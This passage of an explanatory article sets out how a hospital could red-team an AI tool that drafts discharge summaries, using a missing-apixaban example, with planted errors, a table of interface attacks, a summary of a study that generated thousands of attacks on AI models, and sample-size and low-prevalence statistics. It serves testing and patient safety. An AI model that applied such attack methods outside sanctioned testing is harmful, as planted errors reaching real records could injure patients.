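| The GP's practice updates the repeat prescription | Staff assume the hospital stopped the drug on purpose |
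| The patient takes his medicines at home | Nobody has told him to restart it |

The mistake may predate the AI. *REAMINAS*, a study of medicine lists in an emergency department, found that many discrepancies from admission were still there in the discharge letter, including some involving high-risk drugs. If nobody recorded the apixaban on admission, a draft that matched the record would leave it out, and comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

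The map also has to cover what happens well after the doctor signs. In HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, GPs described incomplete medicine lists that left them unsure whether the hospital had stopped a drug or forgotten it. Their practices sometimes took weeks to process the hospital's letters. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Margaret Heal* is a coroner's report on an 86-year-old woman who lived alone. The coroner found no evidence that anyone had given her a document telling her to resume her anticoagulant, although the hospital's procedures required one.

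Mapping has the firmest precedent of the seven steps. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* describes two mandatory English standards, one for manufacturers of health software and one for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how it could affect patients and what controls are in place. But the standards are not enforced nationally, and some hospitals lack the skills to do the work well. Logs also go out of date. HSSIB's separate review of patient record systems describes a hospital trust that extended its prescribing software to children with only the manufacturer's original safety case for adults.

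The mapping team should watch people work instead of relying on the written procedure. In the discharge example, the procedure may require a pharmacist to check every summary even though no pharmacist works on Sundays.

### Building the catalogue

The errors should be ones the tool really makes. An invented error could be too easy to catch, like the hospital in Health City, or a kind the tool never produces. To collect real errors, the team can run the tool on a few hundred past admissions and have clinicians compare the drafts with the records.

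Most of the list will probably be omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for poisoned patients, reports an average of 1.45 omissions per record written by GPT-5.1 and 0.68 per record written by physicians. Fabrications were about equally common in both sets of records.

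How often a summary omits a drug is harder to estimate. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested a tool built into a Dutch hospital's record system. Of the tool's 292 summaries, 20 scored very low on completeness, and five of those lacked details about medication. The researchers looked for missing items only in the low-scoring summaries, and the reviewers could not see the full patient record. A summary missing only one anticoagulant could easily have scored well.

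Software can speed up the search for omissions. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 past admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include in the summary. Their system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and asks a language model whether the AI's draft covers each one. This costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. In a test on 25 admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary.

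The system learned what matters from summaries that doctors wrote. If a hospital's doctors often forgot to include instructions to restart a drug, the system might learn to leave them out too. A hospital should therefore search separately for a short list of drugs that are dangerous to miss, such as anticoagulants and insulin.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) is about a similar blind spot that AI reviewers can have. In one prompt it reproduces, the main question has the AI look for each thing in a note that differs from the transcript. A reviewer that starts from the note could easily overlook a fact that the note leaves out.

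The reviewers' instructions also affect how many errors they count. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues had AI models check 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, with clinicians reviewing samples of the results. Under a strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified error. The researchers then rechecked 1,295 suspected errors, changing only the instructions. Of these, 9.3% were confirmed under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. A hospital should therefore write down its standard before the first count and keep it for the retest, so that the tool doesn't seem to improve only because the reviewers became more lenient.

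The catalogue of test errors should come mainly from drafts that clinicians would use, because they evidently discard many of the worst drafts themselves. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), a study of AI replies to patients, the drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 overall. The errors in the used drafts were more often subtle, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care.

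At least two clinicians should then grade each error as mild, moderate or severe, without seeing each other's grades. The missing apixaban is severe.

### Planting errors in the working interface

Researchers planted problems in simulated patient records long before AI drafts existed. Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014), in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, built two intensive care cases with 14 safety issues in each. They had earlier found that everyday users missed most such issues. Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors*, had clinicians order chemotherapy in a test copy of their hospital's record system and counted the risks they identified and dealt with. Both studies used working record software, which is much closer to practice than showing people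 an AI's answer on a slide.

The discharge test should also use a test copy and fictional patients, because planted errors must never get into a real record. HSSIB found that wrong information can be very difficult to remove once it is there.

Each altered draft should contain exactly one planted error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives a way to check this, in which the checker lists every difference between the original and altered texts, then looks for any other sentence that mentions the same fact. If a tester deletes the instruction to restart apixaban but leaves the drug in the list of current medicines, the draft contains a contradiction, which is probably easier to catch than a complete omission.

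Clinicians should also confirm that each planted error is an error. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used an AI to add unsupported diagnoses to patients' notes, but a clinician who reviewed 24 of these additions judged only 14 to be genuine errors. Without this check, a hospital could blame its doctors for leaving harmless text alone.

Liu and colleagues also made two versions of each record that differed only in the planted diagnosis, so they could isolate its effect. The discharge test should do the same, giving some doctors the draft without apixaban and others the same draft with the correct instruction. The correct version would show how often doctors delete or spoil good text. A third group should write the summary without AI, because some doctors would forget the apixaban even without a faulty draft. Biro's experiment with replies to patients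 had no such group.

### What to attack besides the model

The same AI draft can be safe in one interface and dangerous in another, so the team should also try to break the interface and workflow around the model.

| Attack | In the discharge tool | Failure sought |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-patient context | Open another patient's record while the draft is loading | The draft mixes two patients and the doctor signs it |
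| Stale data | Change the apixaban plan after the tool has written its draft | The summary still contains the old plan |
| Truncated text | Put the restart plan at the end of a very long note | The tool drops the plan without telling anyone |
| Pre-selected accept button | Make "sign" the default choice | Doctors sign drafts they haven't read |
| Lost colour code | Print a red warning in black and white | The reader can't tell it from ordinary text |
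| Suppressed alert | Turn off the reminder about paused drugs | Staff take silence to mean that nothing needs attention |
| Hand-off | Change doctors halfway through the edit | Each assumes the other has checked the medicines |
| Abstention message | Replace the medicines section with "not enough information" | The doctor reads this as "no changes" |
| Text copied forward | Plant an error in an earlier AI-written note | The tool repeats the error, which then looks better supported |

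Several of these failures have already harmed patients where no AI was involved. HSSIB describes a patient who died of pancreatitis, a known complication of the bile-duct procedure performed in hospital. A doctor had drafted the discharge summary before the procedure and then clicked "completed" instead of "save". Nobody updated the summary, so the GP who saw the patient for continuing pain didn't know about the procedure.

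Pre-filled values can be as dangerous as a pre-selected button. HSSIB's review of record systems describes a four-year-old girl who needed 1,520 units of a blood thinner twice a day. The doctor chose an adult strength from a "quick list", and the software filled in a dose that the doctor had to replace by hand. The girl received 15,000 units five times over three days, which contributed to bleeding around her brain.

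Copied text is a newer problem for AI tools, because they increasingly read notes written by other AI tools. In Liu and colleagues' main test, the AI repeated 25% of the planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's condition and 16% of those that seldom do. It almost always listed them as possibilities rather than confirmed diagnoses. Standard measures of summary quality did not detectably change, so a red team has to search the summaries for the planted item.

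A software tester can run some attacks without clinicians, such as putting the restart plan at the end of longer and longer notes to see when it disappears from the draft. Mehri and colleagues report that their tool handled each patient in a separate process and did not cut long notes short. These measures help protect against mixed-up patients and lost text, but a hospital still needs to confirm that its own version has them. But the pre-selected button is dangerous only because of what people do with it, so testing it requires people.

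### What to tell the testers

A few testers should look for faults before the hospital recruits a larger group of clinicians. Their instructions will partly determine what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some told testers to make the AI misbehave in any way they could, while others named and defined one risk.

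The researchers then ran a simulation. They took five real sets of instructions and had a language model adapt each one to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model used each version to write 100 attacks, refined them, and aimed them at five AI models. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI judged which had succeeded.

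| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Description of the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% narrower, 17.3% very specific |

The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the simulation with a frontier model, but the table shouldn't be treated as a recipe. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the kind of harm and how specifically the instructions described it, but the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions. The sets that included examples may therefore have worked better for some other reason. Running thousands of attacks doesn't solve this problem, because there were still only five sets to compare.

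No human testers took part either. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may have reduced success by triggering the models' safety refusals, which a discharge screen doesn't have.

The more general lesson probably does carry over. If testers find few faults, the tool may be safe, or their instructions may have pointed them away from its weaknesses. A hospital could give one group the table of attacks and another group an open challenge, such as finding any way to send this patient home without his apixaban. It should publish both sets of instructions with the results.

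### Real users and a realistic workload

The testers can show that a failure is possible, but to find out how often it happens, the hospital needs people who would really use the tool. HSSIB found that the staff who helped introduce record systems were not always representative of the people who later used them, partly because hospitals had trouble releasing staff from clinical work. For discharge summaries, the right participants are mostly junior doctors. Some of them shouldn't know the patient, because HSSIB found that on long-stay wards whoever was available would complete the summary, including people who had never met the patient.

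Each doctor might review 24 drafts in 72 minutes, or three minutes per draft, while handling phone calls and questions from nurses. Six drafts would contain planted errors, probably far more than a clinic would see, which limits what the results can show about ordinary work. Participants should know that they are in a study and that AI drafts can be wrong, but not how many errors there are or where. The person running the session shouldn't know either, because a glance or a pause could give an error away.

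Suppose the hospital wants to test a panel that lists every medicine the patient took before admission and its status in the draft: continued, changed, paused, stopped or not mentioned. It would randomly assign doctors to the current screen or the one with the panel. Both groups should see the same saved drafts, because the vendor might update the model during the trial.

Changing only the panel avoids Seattle's problem of too many changes at once, but it can miss how changes affect each other. For example, the panel might work only if "sign" is not the default button. The hospital could test all four combinations of panel and button in one trial and measure the average effect of each change without recruiting more doctors. Reliably detecting whether the button changes the panel's effect would take about four times as many doctors, if that difference was as large as the effects themselves.

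### Recording where each error stopped

The team should judge success by the saved record, not by what people say they noticed, because Annie's reviewer noticed the false diagnoses and still filed them. For each planted error, the team should log whether it appeared on the screen, whether the doctor opened the source note, what the doctor signed, and what the pharmacist and the GP's practice did next.

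In an invented example, 100 doctors each get the draft without apixaban, and 60 of them add it. The pharmacist catches 16 of the remaining 40 errors, and the GP's practice catches four of the 24 still left. The other 20 reach the patient. The pass-through rate is 40% at the doctor's signature and 20% at the end. The hospital should report both figures, because the pharmacist may be away at weekends.

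The pharmacist should work from the summaries that the doctors signed, because a fresh set of errors would probably be easier to catch than errors that a doctor has already missed, and would make the pharmacist's check look more effective than it is.

Pass-through rates should be reported by type and severity of error, along with three other outcomes. One is how often people reject good advice, here by deleting or spoiling correct text. Another is the time taken, including the pharmacist's time. The last is harm-weighted loss, which combines the errors into one figure:

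*loss per 1,000 summaries = sum of (errors per 1,000 × pass-through rate × severity weight) + sum of (correct items spoiled per 1,000 × severity weight)*

The next table uses the severity weights from Wu and colleagues' benchmark with invented error rates.

| Error | Per 1,000 drafts | Weight | Pass-through now | Pass-through with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing anticoagulant | 5 | 24 | 40% | 25% |
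| Wrong follow-up date | 30 | 8 | 30% | 30% |
| Minor slip | 100 | 1 | 50% | 60% |

With the panel, uncorrected errors per 1,000 summaries rise from 61 to about 70, because doctors busy with the medicines miss more minor slips. But the loss falls from 170 to 162. A hospital that counted all errors equally would reject the panel, even though it prevented some of the most dangerous ones.

That conclusion can easily reverse, because the panel might also lead some doctors to restart an anticoagulant that a colleague had stopped for good reason. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge*, by HSSIB's predecessor, HSIB, investigated the case of Ann Midson, who received two anticoagulants at once. At a weight of 24, one such restart in 3,000 summaries would cancel the panel's benefit.

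A trial of ordinary drafts is unlikely to measure something that rare. The trial should instead include several patients whose anticoagulant a doctor has rightly stopped. The hospital can then measure how often participants restart the drug and multiply that rate by the number of such patients it discharges.

### How many doctors does the test need?

Say the hospital wants to detect a fall in pass-through from 40% to 25%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the panel makes no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula for the number of judgements on each version of the screen is:

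*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.25, n is 7.85 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225, or about 149. A judgement is one doctor's handling of one planted error, so drafts without errors don't count.

This assumes that the judgements are independent, but careful doctors tend to catch more of the errors than hurried ones, so judgements by the same doctor tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 when each doctor's judgements are all the same. With m judgements per doctor and a correlation of ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Six judgements per doctor and a correlation of 0.2 give a factor of 2. The hospital then needs about 298 judgements, or 50 doctors, for each version of the screen, and 100 doctors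 in total.

The correlation of 0.2 is a guess that a pilot should check. A correlation of 0.4 would require about 75 doctors per version. Giving each doctor more errors helps surprisingly little. At a correlation of 0.2, twelve errors each would still require 40 doctors per version, and each doctor would have to read twice as many drafts.

A cheaper option is for every doctor to use both screens, in random order, with three planted errors on each. This largely cancels out differences between doctors, so about 40 in total could be enough. But a doctor who has just used the panel may keep checking the medicines after it disappears, which would make the panel look less useful than it is. The larger design is safer if the hospital can afford it.

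These numbers are for all the errors together. If only one of each doctor's six errors is a missing anticoagulant, there are 50 judgements of that error per version, enough to reliably detect a fall from 40% to about 16% but not a smaller one. A hospital that mainly cares about missing anticoagulants should plant more of those errors, using several patients so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual case.

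Even if the doctors catch every error in the test, the true pass-through rate may not be zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 independent trials with no failures are compatible with a rate of about 1%. If the 300 trials came from 50 doctors and the factor of 2 applied, they would be worth only about 150 independent trials, and the limit would be about 2%. At those rates, if a hospital's tool left out 400 anticoagulants a year, its doctors could miss four to eight of the omissions.

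### Fixing and retesting

The hospital should choose its limits before it sees any results, because once it has paid for a tool and trained its staff, almost any result can start to look acceptable. It might decide, for example, that no more than 10% of missing anticoagulants may remain uncorrected when the doctor signs, and also set limits on wrong restarts and on time. The panel would fail that test even though it had significantly improved the rate, from 40% to 25%.

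A stronger fix would prevent doctors from signing until they had chosen "restart", "keep paused" or "stop" for every paused anticoagulant. The retest needs new patients and preferably new doctors, because doctors from the first round will be looking for apixaban. The team should also repeat the attacks on the interface, since the fix might introduce a new fault, such as a preselected "restart" that replaces one dangerous default with another.

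A successful retest can miss behaviour that, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, emerges only through sustained use in the real world. A smaller version of the test should follow after a few months, and whenever the vendor changes the model or the hospital changes the form.

### Cost and simulated users

At 72 minutes each, 100 doctors would spend 120 hours in the main trial, not counting the pharmacists' time or case preparation. Forty doctors who each used both screens would need 48 hours. Either total is modest for a large hospital group but daunting for a small hospital. In companies, too, red-teaming competes for time and attention within product release cycles, according to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of tools for red-teaming generative AI.

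It therefore makes sense to start with the cheapest methods. Mapping the steps and running the software-only attacks could expose serious faults before any doctor joins a trial. A few sessions with five or six doctors would then catch the most obvious problems with the screen. The full trial is worth its cost mainly when the hospital needs to know whether a design stops severe errors often enough. Hospitals with the same product could share the catalogue and the test cases, but each would still have to check its own settings.

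AI can help testers find more faults. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 71 people got AI help in probing shopping assistants for failures. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Testers who use AI to look for automation bias could therefore show that bias themselves. In the discharge test, AI could suggest attacks, and people who haven't seen its verdicts could decide which ones worked.

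Simulated doctors are useful for rehearsing the trial and for finding buttons that don't work or cases with two errors instead of one, because a language model can review thousands of drafts overnight. They shouldn't be used to estimate the pass-through rate, since Bean's simulated patients were a poor guide to real people. Two of the main reasons a real doctor might miss the apixaban are the time it takes to read the whole record and the other patients waiting, and neither applies to a simulated doctor, which can read the record in seconds.

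## Do results from a simulation hold in a working clinic?

A simulation can show fairly well which of two screens lets fewer errors through, but it probably underestimates the share of errors that would get through in ordinary work. Participants know they are being watched, which should make them more careful, though the fact that no patient can be harmed should make them less so. Planted errors are also far more common than real ones, and people are much better at finding things that turn up often.

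### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single test session.

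| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Test session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work. In the test session, at least one of the six found each of those 15, and all six found seven of them. The test session produced fewer than half as many misses as normal work, but it should have produced more if the lack of a real patient made people much more careless.

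Rarity may not explain the whole difference. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report them, but their ability to tell targets from everything else (d′) did not reliably change. In the mammogram study, d′ works out at about 1.8 in the test session and 1.4 in normal work. A change in willingness alone would have raised the miss rate from 12% to only about 17%. Interruptions or fatigue may account for some of the rest, although 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

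Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect in experiments where participants learned after every image whether they were right. Clinicians seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be smaller in a clinic than in the laboratory. But the gap was still large for the radiologists, who also didn't learn about their misses as they worked.

Checking a draft is a different task from searching an image, and nobody seems to have run this comparison with AI drafts. The earlier experiments with wrong advice showed no clear effect of the error rate, but the lowest rate they tested was 14%, so they can't show what happens at 1%. If misses rose by the same factor as in the mammogram study, reviewers who missed 10% of planted errors when half the drafts were wrong would miss about 25% in use. A hospital should therefore set the maximum miss rate it allows in testing before launch well below the rate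 it could tolerate on the wards.

Making errors as rare in the simulation as they are in the clinic would take too much of doctors' time. The trial of the medicines panel needed about 298 judgements of planted errors for each screen. If only 1% of drafts contained an error, doctors would have to read 29,800 drafts per screen, which would take almost 1,500 hours at three minutes each. It is more practical to compare two screens at the same high error rate. The better screen in the simulation should usually also be better in the clinic, unless one screen works only while people are unusually alert.

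The rarity of each kind of error matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A doctor who corrects a wrong date in every third draft may still overlook the one draft in 200 that omits an anticoagulant.

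Frequent errors may also keep people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These samples are small, but if the pattern holds, each error a doctor notices in a simulation helps her catch the next one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a compatible explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. A doctor's mind probably wanders less during a 72-minute test than at the end of a night shift.

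A second reviewer may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that reviewers who all see few targets may make the same mistakes.

### Testing without planted errors

In silent running, the model processes real cases but clinicians don't see its output. Staff can measure how often the model errs on the hospital's patients and check whether it receives the right data. Silent running also provides a baseline, as at Penda Health, where the AI checked some clinicians' notes without showing them its alerts. But silent running can't show whether clinicians would accept the model's mistakes. The hospital has to decide in advance what to do if someone reviewing the hidden output sees that a current patient is in danger.

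In a staged release, wards start using the tool at different times, preferably in random order. During the rollout, some wards have it and others don't, which helps separate its effects from those of a bad winter or a new rota. The Pittsburgh hospital couldn't make that comparison because it switched every ward within six days. However, the first wards to use the tool discharge too few patients to reveal rare failures.

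The hospital can also have reviewers list the errors in each AI draft, then check which ones remain in the record the clinician signed. This method measures real errors as often as they occur, without anyone planting false information, but it is slow. If five drafts in 1,000 omit an anticoagulant, reviewers must check 10,000 drafts to find 50 omissions. They should check each record within days of signing, while there is still time to correct any remaining errors.

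### False threats on real bags

Planting errors in live work is much faster, and airports have done it for years. Real bombs are too rare to show how well security officers spot them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) studied a European airport that projected fake threats onto the X-ray images of 2.9% of cabin bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it is a projection. If it is, the officer has to examine the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

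The data covered about 1.2 million projections and 728 officers over four years. Officers who found more of the projected threats were also more likely to find real weapons and dummy bombs that testers tried to smuggle through. But the officers found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the projections. Projection scores were useful for comparing officers, but they overstated the share of real threats the officers would find.

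Some projections are too easy to spot. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screening officers to rate 600 projections. The officers judged that 34% looked wrong or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers could learn to look for bad projections instead of weapons. Similarly, if the wording of planted errors didn't match the tool's usual style, doctors could learn to look for odd wording instead of errors.

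Hospitals would also struggle to score individuals. Buser and colleagues found that comparing officers with modest reliability took about 100 projections per officer, and that justifying consequences such as compulsory retraining took more than 200 on average. A doctor who signed ten drafts a day, with errors planted in 2.9% of them, would need more than a year of working days to see 100 planted errors. A hospital could measure a whole department much sooner.

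Planting errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, students found more of the ordinary Ts and raised no more false alarms. The benefit depended on how closely the extra targets matched the real ones. If a hospital planted only errors in which an anticoagulant was missing, doctors might therefore get better at spotting those errors but not at spotting missing insulin, and the test results would look better than the doctors' performance after the programme ended.

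Adopting the method mainly for that benefit would be unwise. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that sensitivity was no higher with inserted known cases than with two people screening each case.

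### Keeping planted errors away from patients

The mammogram study shows how a hospital can plant cases safely. Evans and colleagues gave each planted case an invented name, date of birth and identification number, and blocked it from official reporting. They used only screening images, which radiologists read hours or days after the X-ray. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case, they revealed that it was planted. The radiologists had agreed to take part. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the same method for routine quality checks.

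Tests with invented patients work in radiology because the radiologist often never meets the patient. A ward doctor would notice that the patient didn't exist. Planting the error in a real patient's draft would be much more dangerous, because the doctor might read that apixaban wasn't on the medication list and tell the patient so before signing anything. Hospitals should therefore plant errors in the live system only for work that staff do remotely, such as reading images or answering routine messages, and test discharge summaries in a copy of the record system.

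A hospital version would need at least these safeguards:

- Every planted error belongs to an invented patient whose record cannot generate orders, letters, prescriptions or bills.
- The software reveals the error when the user signs, before anything reaches another member of staff.
- If the software that plants errors fails, its cases disappear from the queue.
- A named person checks every planted case off a list each day and can stop the programme immediately.
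- Urgent queues contain no planted cases, because each one takes time from a real patient.
- Staff consent in advance, and managers see only group results.

Staff also need to treat every suspicious finding as real. Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. A doctor who noticed a real error could similarly dismiss it as part of the test.

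A hospital that stops each error at the signature still needs a simulation to learn whether a pharmacist would have caught the error.

### What happens after months of use?

A simulation lasts an hour or two, but a hospital may use a tool for years. During that time, clinicians may learn its weaknesses, stop checking it, or lose some of their own skill.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on live video. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, either before or after they began using it routinely. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

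A fall of six percentage points would be serious, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain it. Workloads may have changed. Once the AI was available, doctors used it for only some patients, and those they examined without it may have had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

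| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before AI. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one Budzyń reported. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could hide some loss of skill. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm.

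Budzyń's study measured doctors' skill while they were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. But hospitals seldom give up a tool for good. They are more likely to lose it for a day when the software fails, which is closer to the situation in Budzyń's study. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

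Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven. Where AI adds little, as it did for the experienced Norwegian doctors, a hospital could have doctors handle a random selection of cases without it and track the results. Studies of AI drafts don't yet seem to have followed the same clinicians for months to see whether they start to catch fewer errors.

### What incident reports can show

Incident reports cover real patients and years of use, but they are a poor way to measure risk. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, examined reports to the FDA about TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The company Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added AI to TruDi. In about the three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury.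 It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" linking TruDi or its AI to the injuries. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the lawsuits' allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it.

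Reports per year rose roughly ninefold. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI made surgery more dangerous, because the published figures don't include the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would be unchanged. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report events they would previously have ignored. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same event, and that they can't establish blame on their own.

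Totals across devices are even harder to interpret. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may have nothing to do with AI. The totals also exclude AI errors that nobody noticed, so omissions probably go unreported more often than obvious mistakes.

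Better reporting networks can help with some of this. In one such network, MedSun, more than 300 clinical facilities report device problems through a secure website and work with the FDA to understand them (FDA, 2026). But even staff at a cooperative hospital may not know what was on the screen when a problem occurred.

At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal event, and that some of the other incidents involved problems displaying data, not the AI. The company declined to explain each incident fully.

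Medtronic may be right about its algorithm, but detecting a rhythm correctly doesn't help the patient if the doctor can't see it. An investigator would need to know what the display showed, where the warning appeared and what the user had to click to find it, and the phrase "user confusion" includes none of those details.

Reports rarely contain this information because people usually write them from memory, after the screen has changed. The record system may keep the signed note but delete the draft, or log that an alert fired without recording whether another window covered it. The vendor may have updated the model since then, and another hospital's settings may produce a different screen. Memory can't reliably fill these gaps. Mosier's pilots, for example, "remembered" cues that had never appeared.

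Hospitals could fix much of this by automatically saving the model's version, the data it received, a screenshot and the user's clicks whenever someone signs a draft or closes a serious alert. These logs would need strict privacy controls and a limit on how long the hospital keeps them. Some hospitals and vendors may resist keeping them because they could show that a warning a doctor ignored was almost impossible to see.
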